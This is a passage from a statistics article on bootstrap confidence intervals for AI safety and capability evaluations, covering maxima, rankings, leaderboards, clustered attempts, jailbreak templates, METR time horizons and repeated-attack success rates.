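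A mid-median of 3.98 is also harder to interpret, since no response has that score. Chen, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Upper- and Lower-Quantile Functions with an Emphasis on Discrete Populations* that mid-quantiles effectively describe a smoothed population instead of the original one, so a range between two mid-quantiles that should contain 95% of future scores can contain fewer. They propose a pair of alternatives that give a wider range with at least the intended coverage. For harm scores, it is usually simpler to report the share of responses at or above a chosen cutoff, with a Wilson interval.

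## What goes wrong when the score is a maximum, an absolute gap or a ranking?

When the true rates behind these scores are tied or nearly tied, a 95% percentile interval can miss the true score far more than 5% of the time, and more data doesn't fix it. The interval tends to be too high for the highest failure rate among several categories and too low for the lowest failure rate among several safeguards, which makes the best safeguard look safer than it is.

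### Why a kink breaks the bootstrap

In the weapons and fraud example, with six unsafe responses in each category of 100 prompts, the worst category's observed rate is 6%. If the tester resamples each category separately, the two rates usually differ, and the maximum is the higher one. The resampled maximum therefore averages 7.3%, and its percentile interval is 4% to 12%, compared with 2% to 11% for either category alone.

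*Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* gives an exact condition for this kind of failure. Let θ be the list of true rates, and let g be the function that turns rates into a score. The directional derivative of g at θ, in the direction h, is

g′(θ; h) = lim (t ↓ 0) [g(θ + th) − g(θ)] / t.

Because t only takes positive values, the directional derivative can have unrelated slopes in opposite directions. For g(x) = |x| at zero, it is |h|, so the score rises at the same rate whether x moves left or right. For max(a, b) at a tie, it is max(h₁, h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the changes in a and b. If a is larger than b, it is h₁. A function is fully differentiable only if its directional derivative is linear in h, and |h| and max(h₁, h₂) are not linear.

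Linearity matters because the bootstrap adds a second layer of noise to the first. With n prompts, suppose the errors of the observed rates, multiplied by √n, approach a normally distributed Z. The errors of the score then approach g′(θ; Z). The gap between a resampled score and the observed one behaves like

g′(θ; Z + Z\*) − g′(θ; Z),

where Z\* is fresh noise with the same distribution and Z stays fixed, because the tester has only one dataset. If g′ is linear, the Z terms cancel and leave g′(θ; Z\*), which has the right distribution. At a kink they don't cancel, so the result depends on the luck of the original sample. The paper's theorem says that when the underlying estimates are asymptotically normal, the standard bootstrap is consistent if and only if g is fully differentiable at the true rates. (There is a technical condition on the normal limit, which failure rates strictly between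 0 and 1 satisfy.)

The percentile interval still works for a pass mark even though the bootstrap is inconsistent there, so inconsistency alone doesn't determine coverage. The argument for the pass mark applies only to scores based on a single rate, so coverage for a maximum has to be calculated separately.

### The highest of several tied rates

Suppose K categories have the same true failure rate and the same large number of prompts, and their errors are independent.

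1. The observed rate in category j is Z_j standard errors above the true rate, where Z_j is a standard normal number.
2. Resampling adds fresh noise Z_j\*. The resampled maximum is at or below the true rate only if Z_j + Z_j\* ≤ 0 in every category.
3. With the data held fixed, the probability of this is Φ(−Z₁) × … × Φ(−Z_K). Each factor is uniform between 0 and 1, for the same reason as in the coin-flip theorem.
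4. The percentile interval contains the true rate if the product is between 0.025 and 0.975. Minus the logarithm of a uniform number has an exponential distribution, and the sum of K of these has a Gamma(K, 1) distribution.

The limiting coverage is therefore the probability that a Gamma(K, 1) variable lies between −ln 0.975 and −ln 0.025, or 0.025 and 3.69. The sample size doesn't appear in this formula. The chance of exceeding the upper limit x = 3.69, which puts the whole interval above the truth, is

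e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x^(K−1)/(K−1)!).

For two categories this is 0.025 × 4.69, or 11.7%.

| Tied categories | Coverage | Interval wholly above the truth | Average observed maximum | Average resampled maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 11.7% | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 31% | 69% | 1.16 | 1.64 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 1.54 | 2.18 |

The last two columns show distance above the true rate, in standard errors. With ten categories, the sample has to be unusual for even 2.5% of the resampled maxima to be as low as the true rate.

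At ordinary sample sizes, poor coverage of the maximum can be hard to notice because pass/fail counts are whole numbers. With two categories of 100 prompts and a true rate of exactly 6% in both, the binomial distribution gives coverage of 95.8%. If the true rate is 5.99%, coverage is 88.5%, because some intervals start at exactly 6% and therefore miss the true value.

*Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem* (2024) simulates a related score, the largest of several shares of one sample, using 2,000 datasets per setting and 500 resamples per dataset. The bootstrap interval's coverage was 96.7% for 10 observations with true shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. It was 85.5% for 20 observations with true shares of 40%, 40% and 20%.

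When three shares were tied at one third, coverage was zero with 10, 20 or 40 observations and 8.2% with 30. Coverage is much lower than the 71% that the Gamma formula gives for three independent categories because shares must add up to 1, so the largest of three can never be below a third. It can equal a third only if the observations split evenly, which is possible with 30 but not with 10, 20 or 40. Failure rates in separate categories don't have to add up to 1, so the Gamma formula is the better guide for them.

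The formula also assumes independent errors, which is reasonable for categories with different prompts but less so for several models tested on the same prompts. If the models tend to fail on the same prompts, their rates rise and fall together and the problem is milder. If they fail on exactly the same prompts, the maximum is just the rate they all share.

### Choosing the best safeguard

The same calculation applies to a minimum, with the direction reversed. Suppose a developer tests five safeguards on separate sets of 200 prompts, and each has a true failure rate of 6%. The lowest observed rate averages 4.1%, and the lowest resampled rate averages a little over 3%. In large samples, the percentile interval for the lowest rate falls entirely below the true rate 69% of the time.

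An interval that is too low for the best safeguard is a more dangerous error than one that is too high for the worst category, which is the maximum. The first may lead a developer to release a model with less protection than the report suggests, while the second may lead it to spend effort on a problem that is smaller than it looks.

Repeating the choice of safeguard inside every resample gives worse coverage here than computing an interval for the chosen safeguard alone. The chosen safeguard's own interval misses on the low side if the lowest of the five results is more than 1.96 standard errors below the truth. The probability that none of the five is that low is 0.975⁵, so coverage is about 88%, compared with 31% for the bootstrapped minimum. With ten safeguards, coverage is 78% for the chosen safeguard's interval and 0.5% for the bootstrapped minimum. The chosen safeguard's interval still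 doesn't correct for the selection, but bootstrapping the minimum adds a second round of selection.

### When one category clearly leads

The problem disappears when one category's true rate is far above the others, but there is no sharp border between tied and untied. *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions* covers the range in between by letting the gap between two rates shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so that it stays the same number of standard errors wide. The errors of the maximum then approach

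max(Z₁ + λ₁, Z₂ + λ₂) − max(λ₁, λ₂),

where λ₁ − λ₂ is the gap between the true rates multiplied by √n. Adding the resampling noise to this formula gives the coverage for two categories with equal standard errors:

| True lead of the worst category, in standard errors | Coverage | Interval wholly above the truth | Interval wholly below the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.3% | 11.7% | under 0.1% |
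| 1 | 95.3% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 96.2% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 95.6% | 2.6% | 1.8% |

With two categories, coverage recovers quickly as one category's lead over the other grows. At a lead of one standard error, coverage is above 95%, although nearly all the misses are still on the high side. At three standard errors, the misses are split almost evenly between the high and low sides.

In the running example, one standard error is 2.4 percentage points for a category with 100 prompts, so a lead of three standard errors is about 7 points. With 10,000 prompts per category, a lead of 0.7 points would be enough. More data therefore helps only if the true rates differ.

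Categories in real safety tests can be small enough for this to matter. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) tests four models and ranks harm categories by how urgently they need better defences. It puts malicious use first, citing GPT-4's failure rate of 21.42% there. In the information and safety category, three of the models, GPT-4 among them, tie at 7.14% and the fourth has 10.71%. All three percentages are rounded multiples of 1/28. If each category had 28 prompts, GPT-4 gave six unsafe responses for malicious use and two for information and safety. The Wilson intervals would be 10% to 40% and 2% to 23%, so the order of the two categories could easily change with new prompts.

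### The absolute gap between two models

An absolute gap has a kink at zero, where two models are equally safe. It can't be negative, so resampling noise in either direction increases it from zero. With a continuous score, the resampled gap would practically never be exactly zero, so the 2.5th percentile would be above zero and the interval would never contain the true gap for two equally safe models.

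Failure counts are whole numbers, so exact ties do occur. The interval contains zero if at least 2.5% of resamples give both models the same number of failures. For two models tested on separate sets of n prompts, with observed rates r₁ and r₂ and counts that differ by d, the probability of a tie is approximately

e^(−d²/(2v)) / √(2πv), where v = n × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)].

Suppose both models have a true failure rate of 10%. With 200 prompts each, the standard deviation of the difference in counts, √v, is about 6. If the observed counts are equal, 6.6% of resamples are ties. This share usually stays above 2.5% when the counts differ by eight or less, as they do in about 84% of tests. With 5,000 prompts each, √v is about 30 and at most 1.3% of resamples are ties. That is below 2.5%, so the interval almost always excludes zero.

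| Prompts per model | Coverage of a true gap of zero |
|---|---|
| 200 | 84% |
| 500 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 44% |
| 5,000 | 0% |

Coverage gets worse with more data because ties become rarer. An evaluator who treats an interval that excludes zero as evidence of a difference would find a difference in every large comparison of equally safe models.

The percentile interval for an absolute gap often misses zero by very little. If two models have 510 and 490 failures in 5,000 prompts each, the interval is 0.02 to 1.6 percentage points. The lower end is small enough that the models may be practically the same, but a reader who only checks whether the interval includes zero will wrongly conclude that they differ. The signed difference has no kink at zero, and its interval for the same data is −0.8 to 1.6 points, which includes zero.

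### Ranks

A tiny change in one true score can move a model several places in a ranking, whereas a maximum has kinks but no jumps. In *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020) define a unit's rank as one plus the number of units with a strictly higher true value. If models are ranked by safety this way, two models tied for the best score both have rank 1, and the next model has rank 3.

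In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) use a stricter definition for ties. They treat a tied model's true rank as a set of places and count an interval as correct only if it contains the whole set. *An improvement of Tukey's HSD with application to ranking institutions* (2017) justifies this by pointing out that a small change in true performance could give the model any place in the set.

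When two models are equally good, the coin-flip theorem applies to the share of resamples in which a given model comes first. Hall and Miller (2009), in *Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking*, proved a general version for any fixed number of independent samples. The real distribution of a model's rank depends on the true gaps between scores, measured in standard errors, but the bootstrap distribution depends on those gaps plus the noise in the observed scores. The extra noise does not fade as the sample grows, and it distorts the rank probabilities whenever true scores are tied or the gap between them is comparable to the standard error. Hall and Miller also found that the bootstrap often correctly identifies which ranks are possible, even though it gets their probabilities wrong.

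*Confidence Intervals for Population Ranks in the Presence of Ties* (Xie, Singh and Zhang, 2009) warns that the usual bootstrap and Bayesian intervals for ranks may fall short of their stated coverage when there are ties or near-ties. In its data, the performance of 79 health facilities for US veterans was hard to tell apart. *Confidence Intervals for Recursive Journal Impact Factors* (2022), which ranks academic journals, describes the practical result as simple bootstrap intervals for ranks that are too narrow and make the ranking look more certain than it is.

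Mogstad and colleagues consider several populations with identical true values and independent normal errors, so that every true rank is 1. With two populations, the bootstrap's lower limit for the rank has the intended coverage. With three or more, the coverage is too low, and it tends to zero as the number of populations grows. A model whose observed score is low by chance comes first in a resample only if it outscores every model with a higher observed score, which is very unlikely when there are many of them. The paper's proof also implies that an interval cutting off 2.5% at each end has coverage below about 86% with ten tied models and below about 60% with 100.

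### Leaderboards

Organisers of AI competitions already publish bootstrap ranks. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (2026), which reports on a contest to detect hallucinations in models that process images and text, gives a 95% interval for each team's rank from 25,000 resamples. It also gives the share of resamples in which each team beats the team one place below. This share was around 0.35 to 0.47 for neighbouring teams near the top, and the organisers warn against taking small differences to mean that one team is really better.

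A high share would also need caution, because it can occur when two systems are equally good. In that case, the share of resamples in which the observed leader stays ahead is roughly uniform between 50% and 100% across repeated comparisons, so it would be above 95% in about one comparison out of ten.

LMArena ranks chatbots by users' votes between pairs of answers. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) explains that the site computes bootstrap intervals for the models' scores and ranks a model below only those whose intervals lie entirely above its own, so several models can share a place. This seems better than bootstrapping the ranks directly, because the scores are smooth functions of the votes and the ranking is derived from their intervals afterwards.

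A leaderboard winner's score has the same bias as a maximum. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) measured this bias on 14 benchmarks of general ability. They ranked the models on a random half of each benchmark's tasks, scored the leader again on the other half, and repeated this 200 times. Across the benchmarks, the leader's score on the first half averaged 2.4 percentage points too high. The bias is large enough to matter, and it isn't an artifact of the bootstrap, which this test doesn't use.

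With half of the 500 software tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the bias was 2.0 points. The bias shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many. The full benchmark should therefore have a bias of about 1.4 points, and a simulation that Xu and colleagues fitted to it gave 1.41.

In Xu and colleagues' February 2026 snapshot of that leaderboard, two models tied for first place at 79.2%. Xu and colleagues used smaller resamples to correct the bootstrap's failure at ties. They estimated that the top score was 0.9 points too high and that 13 of the 173 models could not be clearly separated at the top. The leading score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. A safety leaderboard with a few hundred prompts and many similar models would have the same problem. If it ranked models by failure rate, the winner's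 published rate would tend to be too low.

Decisions based on such rankings can go wrong even when nobody reports an interval. Mogstad and colleagues re-examined an experiment that helped low-income families in the Seattle area move to neighbourhoods ranked in the top third for children's later incomes. Using a method that allows for ties, they found that 395 of the 397 neighbourhoods could have belonged in the top third.

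## Which parts of the evaluation have to be resampled?

To estimate how a model would do on new prompts, the tester has to resample whole prompts, each with all its attempts. Resampling only the attempts shows only how much the score would change if the tester ran the same prompts again. A bootstrap interval includes only the variation from what the tester resamples, so anything held fixed, such as the judge or the model's instructions, adds nothing to its width.

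With one attempt per prompt, as in the running example, resampling prompts accounts for both the choice of prompts and the randomness of the model's responses. If each prompt has several attempts, the tester has to choose what to resample.

### The same prompts or new ones

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) calls the two targets benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. For a safety test, these correspond to the failure rate on these 200 prompts and the failure rate in the population they came from.

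Keller and colleagues evaluated 22 frontier language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST's *New Report* summarizes the work and shows the results for GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The usual standard error formula divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. Its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the formula accounts for variation from drawing new questions, while benchmark accuracy applies only to a fixed set. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In those pairs, one model was better on the benchmark's questions, but the order might have reversed on a new set.

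Keller and colleagues also tried a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, the log-odds that an AI model answers a question correctly are the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simple averaging, but its intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on the extra assumptions, and a bell curve may fit safety prompts badly if most of them never produce an unsafe response and a few nearly always do.

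The fixed-prompt question suits a developer who reruns a list of known attacks after every update to check that none works again. Most safety claims are about prompts that nobody has written yet, so they need the wider interval. Even that interval assumes that the prompts resemble a random sample. If experts picked them by hand, the interval shows how sensitive the score is to the particular prompts they picked, and it may be a poor guide to the score on prompts in general.

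### The variance with repeated attempts

Suppose the tester runs each of N prompts k times. Prompt i produces an unsafe response with probability p_i, and these probabilities average p over the population of prompts. We can derive the variance of the overall failure rate in four steps.

1. A single response to a randomly drawn prompt is 0 or 1, with variance σ² = p(1 − p).
2. This variance has two parts. The differences between prompts contribute Var(p_i), which we can write as ρσ². The randomness of the responses to a given prompt contributes the remaining (1 − ρ)σ².
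3. Averaging k attempts divides only the second part by k, because all the attempts share the same p_i. The variance of one prompt's average is ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k.
4. The prompts are independent, so averaging over N of them divides the whole expression by N.

Rearranging gives

Var(failure rate) = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (Nk).

The intraclass correlation ρ is the correlation between two attempts on the same prompt. If ρ is 0, every prompt is equally risky, and Nk attempts give as much information as one attempt on each of Nk separate prompts. If ρ is 1, each prompt either always fails or never does, and repeating it adds no information.

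For example, suppose that 8% of prompts in the population produce an unsafe response three times out of four and the rest never do. The failure rate is then 6%, as in the running example, and ρ is 0.73. A tester who runs 200 prompts five times each has 1,000 responses. Treating these as independent gives a standard error of √(0.06 × 0.94/1,000), or 0.75 percentage points. The correct standard error is √(1 + 4 × 0.73) = 1.98 times as large, so the mistake makes the interval about half as wide as it should be.

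These are the typical results of four ways of resampling the same 1,000 responses:

| What the tester resamples | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts within each prompt | 0.35 points | 5.3% to 6.7% |
| All 1,000 attempts, as if unrelated | 0.75 points | 4.5% to 7.5% |
| Whole prompts, with all their attempts | 1.49 points | 3.1% to 8.9% |
| Prompts, then attempts within each | 1.53 points | 3.0% to 9.0% |

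Resampling whole prompts is an example of the cluster bootstrap. Drawing prompts and then attempts within each is the hierarchical bootstrap.

With one attempt per prompt, the standard error was 1.68 points. Five times as many responses have reduced it by only 11%, while 1,000 different prompts with one attempt each would have more than halved it. If writing a new prompt costs c times as much as running and grading one attempt, the most precise design for a given budget has about

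k = √(c(1 − ρ)/ρ)

attempts per prompt. With ρ at 0.73, that is about three attempts if a new prompt costs as much as 20 attempts, and one attempt if the costs are equal.

The value of ρ can differ between tests with the same average score. NIST reports that a group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading simple tables and one about judging whether arguments are logically valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, and their performance varied more from one table question to the next. So ρ was higher for the tables, and repeated attempts would have added less.

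### OpenAI's intervals for o3 and o4-mini

In the April 2025 system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) resampled only the attempts. Every resample contained every problem, with a fresh draw from the attempts at it. The intervals were for pass@1, the probability that a model solves a problem in one attempt, in tests of dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI warned that this method can underestimate uncertainty for very small datasets, because it leaves out the differences between problems. It added that the intervals can be too narrow when a problem's pass rate is near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. A problem that the model solved in four attempts out of four adds no variation, although the model might fail a fifth.

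The warning is correct but too narrow, because large datasets are affected too. The real standard error for new problems and the one from resampling attempts both shrink with the square root of the number of problems, so the missing uncertainty gets smaller in absolute terms but the ratio between the two stays the same. In the example above, resampling attempts gives an interval about a quarter of the correct width, whether there are 200 prompts or 20,000.

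The method also underestimates how much the score would vary if the same problems were rerun. With k attempts per problem, the resampled variance is on average (k − 1)/k of the true variance, which is 80% with five attempts, 50% with two, and zero with one.

In one of OpenAI's tests, an analyst can resample only the trials. The test placed the models in two simulated computer networks, with 30 trials per configuration in one and 16 in the other. Resampling the trials can show how reliably a model breaks into each network, but two networks are too few to estimate how much the result would vary across others. OpenAI analysed the two separately, which avoids implying that its results account for that variation.

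The card's refusal and jailbreak tables have no intervals. In the extremist propaganda category, o4-mini correctly refused 28 of 30 prompts. If each prompt had one attempt, resampling attempts within each prompt would have given an interval of zero width, whereas the Wilson interval for the failure rate is 1.8% to 21.3%.

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't describe this method, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still uses it.

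### A simulation of the alternatives

In July 2026, engineers at the job-search company Indeed published a simulation of the main ways to resample repeated attempts. The simulated model sorted inputs into four categories, and its true accuracy on a single attempt was 70%. For each combination of inputs and attempts, they generated 2,000 datasets and drew 5,000 resamples from each. They compared four methods for repeated attempts:

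- Single-draw resampling draws inputs and keeps one randomly chosen attempt for each.
- The cluster bootstrap draws inputs and keeps all their attempts.
- The hierarchical bootstrap draws inputs, then draws attempts within each.
- Majority-label resampling first replaces each input's attempts with their most common label, then draws inputs.

With 200 inputs, the results for 95% intervals were:

| Method | Coverage, 3 attempts | Width, 3 attempts | Coverage, 5 attempts | Width, 5 attempts |
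|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single draw | 100.0% | 12.7 points | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Cluster | 94.8% | 7.5 points | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Hierarchical | 98.7% | 9.5 points | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
| Majority label | 6.7% | 10.9 points | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

An ordinary bootstrap with one attempt per input had 96.0% coverage and a width of 12.7 points. Single-draw resampling gives the same width because each resample also has one attempt per input. But the reported accuracy averages all the attempts, so it is more precise than an accuracy based on one attempt per input, and the single-draw interval is far too wide for it.

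The hierarchical bootstrap is too wide because it counts the randomness of the attempts twice. The observed average for each input already contains that randomness, and drawing attempts again adds more. The extra variance is

σ² × (1 − ρ)(k − 1) / (Nk²).

With five attempts and the simulation's ρ of about 0.025, this formula predicts a width of 7.8 points, which matches the table. The increase is small when ρ is high. In the example with 1,000 responses, the standard error rose only from 1.49 to 1.53 points.

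Majority labels fail for a different reason, which is that they estimate another quantity. Suppose there are two possible labels and every attempt is correct with probability 0.7. The majority of three attempts is correct if two or three of them are, which has probability

3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784.

With more data, the interval would narrow around 78.4%, not 70%. With two attempts and ties broken at random, the majority label is right exactly as often as a single attempt, and Indeed's coverage in that case was 95.3%. Majority labels are the right choice if the deployed system takes a majority vote.

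Scoring each prompt by the majority of its responses can make a model look much safer than it is. If every prompt has a 6% chance of an unsafe response, the majority of three responses is unsafe only 1.0% of the time. But if 8% of prompts fail three times out of four and the rest never fail, the overall failure rate is still 6%, while the majority rate is 6.8%. The size and direction of the error depend on how the failures are spread over the prompts.

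The simulation makes repeated attempts look unusually valuable. Its inputs differed only in their true category, and accuracy varied from just 62% to 77% across the four categories, so a new attempt was almost as useful as a new input. Indeed also ran five small models on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning, with five attempts per question. The score was the gain in accuracy from telling a model to reason step by step, and estimates of ρ for this score ranged from about 0 to 0.89. On the mathematics questions, five attempts cut the interval's width by 54% for Qwen 3 8B and by 3% for Gemma 3 12B.

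A tester can estimate ρ from a pilot with several attempts per prompt. If B is the variance of the prompts' averages multiplied by k, and W is the average variance within prompts, both computed with the usual correction for degrees of freedom, then

ρ ≈ (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W).

Indeed suggests starting with three or five attempts and using the estimate to decide whether more are worthwhile. Attempts at the same prompt also have to be independent, which they aren't if the system stores an earlier answer and returns it again.

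In the MMLU-Pro comparison, each question's answers under both instructions also stayed together in every resample. The same approach works for two models tested on the same prompts. Suppose one model fails 12 of 200 prompts and the other fails eight, including four that both fail. Resampling the models separately gives a standard error of 2.2 percentage points for the difference, while keeping the pairs together gives 1.7, because prompts that both models fail don't affect the difference.

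### Clustered standard errors

The cluster bootstrap has a simple formula as its counterpart. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommended clustered standard errors for language model evaluations. For n responses with results y, average ȳ and groups of related responses, the formula is

standard error = (1/n) × √( Σ over groups (Σ within the group (y − ȳ))² ).

The formula adds up the deviations in each group before squaring them. If all five attempts on a prompt fail, the square of their summed deviations is 25 times the square of a single attempt's deviation. Squaring each deviation before adding would give only five times.

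Miller considered the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. Indeed's results support this for a plain average. With 200 inputs and five attempts at each, intervals based on the standard error of the inputs' averages had 94.7% coverage. Cluster bootstrap intervals had 95.2% coverage and were nearly the same width. Indeed still prefers the bootstrap because it needs no new formula for scores such as Cohen's κ, which measures agreement after allowing for chance. The cluster bootstrap's coverage for κ was 94.3% in the same setting.

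For a failure rate, a tester can average each prompt's attempts and compute an ordinary standard error from the averages, as Inspect does by default.

### Attacks that share a template

Prompts can also be related to one another. A jailbreak template is a fixed text, such as a role-playing scenario, into which an attacker inserts different harmful requests. If a model has learned to recognise the scenario, it may refuse every request in it. The variance formula still applies, with templates in place of prompts and requests in place of attempts.

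Suppose a tester puts 20 requests into each of ten templates, making 200 prompts. In the population of templates, a quarter work on a quarter of requests and the rest never work, so the failure rate is 6.25% and the correlation within a template, ρ, is 0.2. Even a correlation of 0.2 matters a lot when the groups are large. With 20 requests per template, it makes the variance 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8, times as large as for 200 unrelated prompts. The standard error rises from 1.71 to 3.75 points, and the 200 prompts contain about as much information as 42 unrelated ones. Adding an unlimited number of requests to the same ten templates would reduce the standard error only to 3.42 points.

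The tester should therefore resample whole templates if the claim is about attacks with new templates. If the claim is only about these ten templates, for instance because they are the most widely used, the tester can keep all ten in every resample and draw requests within each template.

Resampling templates works poorly when there are few of them. With five templates, only 126 different resamples are possible, however many the computer draws. The interval is also too narrow, for the same reasons as in a test with very few prompts. If the templates' failure rates followed a bell curve, a standard-error interval from the cluster bootstrap would have this coverage:

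| Number of templates | Approximate coverage |
|---|---|
| 5 | 85% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 30 | 94% |

According to Indeed, Field and Welsh found the same weakness in 2007 when they studied the cluster bootstrap with far fewer groups than Indeed's 100 or more. For J templates, a Student-t multiplier with J − 1 degrees of freedom corrects much of the shortfall, as does Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval with J in place of the number of prompts.

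Neither correction helps if most templates never work. In the example, there is a 6% chance that none of the tester's ten templates work. The data then contain no failures, and the interval has zero width. The rule of three applied to 200 prompts would give an upper bound of about 1.5%, far below the true rate of 6.25%. For ten templates, the exact formula behind the rule, 1 − 0.05^(1/10), gives an upper bound of 26% on the share of templates that work. That bound is correct but not very informative, so the tester needs more templates.

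Many test sets put the same requests into every template, so prompts can be related by sharing a template or a request. One option is to draw templates and requests separately in each resample. A prompt whose template is drawn twice and whose request is drawn three times then counts six times. This method reflects the variation from both templates and requests, but it counts some of the remaining noise more than once, which tends to make the interval somewhat too wide.

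### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates whether AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, faces the same problem with software tasks. Its time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time. As an analysis by METR (2026) explains, the probability of success on a task of length t is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both from pass/fail results on about 230 tasks. The tasks belong to about 80 families, each with between one and 20 similar tasks, and a model usually attempts each task several times.

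METR uses a three-level hierarchical bootstrap. It resamples task families, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and refits the curve to each resample. The families matter for the same reason as jailbreak templates, since a model that can do one task in a family can often do the others.

Results from repeated attempts at the same task are strongly correlated too. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on each task in the mixed group, ρ would be about 0.67. With METR's six runs per task, treating the runs as independent would then halve the width of the interval for the average success rate on these tasks.

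Even with the tasks resampled, METR's intervals are wide:

| Model | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

In a January note on the limits of the measure (METR, 2026), the author took the Opus 4.5 interval literally and had "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The author added that comparisons between models are a little more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

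The upper ends are so high because the suite had few tasks that the best models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives this as the reason for the Opus 4.6 interval and doesn't take the estimate of 12 hours literally. METR (2026) had already expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A resample that leaves out several of the hard tasks can still produce a very long horizon. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

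A few tasks can change the estimate a lot. When METR removed the 34 publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well. More attempts at the same tasks would not have revealed this sensitivity. METR considers the choice of tasks the most important source of uncertainty, ahead of the choice of statistical model. For recent AI models, reasonable alternatives to the curve lowered the horizon by up to 35%, but it generally stayed inside the interval.

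Resampling tasks and attempts within each family probably makes METR's intervals somewhat too wide, for the same reason that Indeed's hierarchical intervals were too wide. If each family had three unrelated tasks, resampling tasks within families would widen the interval for an average over families by almost 30%. The effect is smaller if the tasks in a family are closely related, and it disappears for families with a single task.

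The bootstrap also leaves out the uncertainty in the human completion times, which it treats as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

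METR updated its measurements in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Longer tasks should help bring down the upper ends of the intervals, provided they come from enough separate families.

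## Can resampling describe success over many attack attempts?

Resampling can describe success over k attempts if the tester makes k attempts on every prompt and resamples whole prompts. Resampling the attempts within each prompt makes the model look safer than it is, and no resampling method can show what would happen with many more attempts than the tester made. Attackers can retry, so a model with a low attack success rate on one attempt may still offer little protection.

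### Three rates for repeated attempts

An attempt succeeds if it gets an unsafe response. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then in k attempts the probability of

- at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k,
- no success is (1 − p)^k,
- success every time is p^k.

Averaging these over the prompts gives the any-of-k rate, the survival rate and the all-of-k rate. The survival rate is 100% minus the any-of-k rate, so an interval for one gives an interval for the other. In capability tests, the any-of-k rate is called pass@k and the all-of-k rate is called pass^k. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, use pass@k to test whether an agent that fails a task can succeed by retrying, and pass^k to test whether its success is reproducible.

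All three rates depend on how the successes are spread over the prompts. Here are two populations with the same one-attempt rate as the running example:

| Population of prompts | One attempt | Any of 5 | Any of 10 | Any of 100 | All of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt succeeds 6% of the time | 6% | 26.6% | 46.1% | 99.8% | under 0.001% |
| 8% succeed three times out of four, the rest never | 6% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 1.9% |

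A persistent attacker would eventually succeed with every prompt in the first population, but with only 8% of those in the second.

### Exactly k attempts per prompt

If the tester makes exactly k attempts on each prompt, each prompt contributes a single 1 or 0, as in PersistBench. The any-of-k rate is the average of these values, so everything that holds for a plain failure rate also holds here, including the Wilson interval's advantage in small tests.

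The attempts on a prompt don't have to be independent, because the calculation uses only the final 0 or 1 for each prompt. An attacker can use what it learned from the first attempt in the second. The tester can also stop after the first success, since later attempts can't change that prompt's result.

### Resampling attempts within a prompt

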